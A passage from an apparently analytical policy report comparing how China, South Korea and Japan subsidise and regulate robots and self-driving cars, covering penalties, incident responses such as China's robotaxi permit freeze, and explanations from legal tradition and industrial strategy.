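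|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | City subsidies for robots, averaging about 17.5% of the cost | Standards for driver assistance and self-driving cars from 2027 | Suspended permits, recalls | National permit freeze after Wuhan, cause unpublished |
| South Korea | Robot plan worth over 3 trillion won, partly private money | Duties for high-impact AI, plus workplace safety law | AI fines up to 30 million won, mostly deferred; trials after fatal workplace accidents | Police investigation of managers after the 2023 robot death |
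| Japan | 380 billion yen for physical AI this fiscal year | Machine and road safety law, but only guidance on AI as such | None for unsafe AI under the AI law | Service stopped at Eiheiji, cause published |

All three governments have given strategic reasons for supporting AI. Those reasons clearly accompany light rules only in South Korea and Japan, where they concern growth and competition more than dependence on foreign suppliers. *AI White Paper 2.0*, a Japanese policy paper on the website of the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, cites American deregulation and Chinese investment in robots as reasons to change policy. Theories of regulatory competition predict this kind of pressure, but the paper has no legal force.

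China's oversight of driver assistance was weak compared with its oversight of similar goods until 2026, but is now becoming stricter than its oversight of ordinary cars. South Korea comes closer to tolerating unsafe AI. Large companies had about a year to prepare for the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which then applied in full, whereas they had 13 months to prepare for the AI Basic Act and then got at least another year without ordinary fines. Japan's AI law is light on every industry, so it doesn't single out strategic ones for lenient treatment.

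Nobody can tell yet whether any of this has increased harm, because a few well-known accidents can't supply injury rates.

Ageing helps to explain why all three countries want robots, but legal tradition better explains why their rules differ. Japanese ministries have long relied on advice that companies follow voluntarily, so a law without fines may restrain a company more in Japan than it would in the United States. Yet this tradition doesn't prevent Japan from writing binding rules, as it did for factory robots in 1983.

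China's strictness has a simpler economic explanation under the motor model. Its carmakers already produce cheaply at home, so a somewhat costlier safety rule won't close their factories. This explanation fits robotaxis less well, because Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's main competitors, still lose money, and the freeze stopped them from expanding even though their cars hadn't failed.

Fear of discrediting a favoured industry fits the robotaxi freeze better. It can also explain why the authorities acted fast but published so little, since both protect the industry's reputation. If this fear is the main motive, Chinese regulators should respond more strongly to a stalled taxi on a busy road than to a factory robot that injures a worker out of public view. Accident records that identified the machine involved would let researchers check this.
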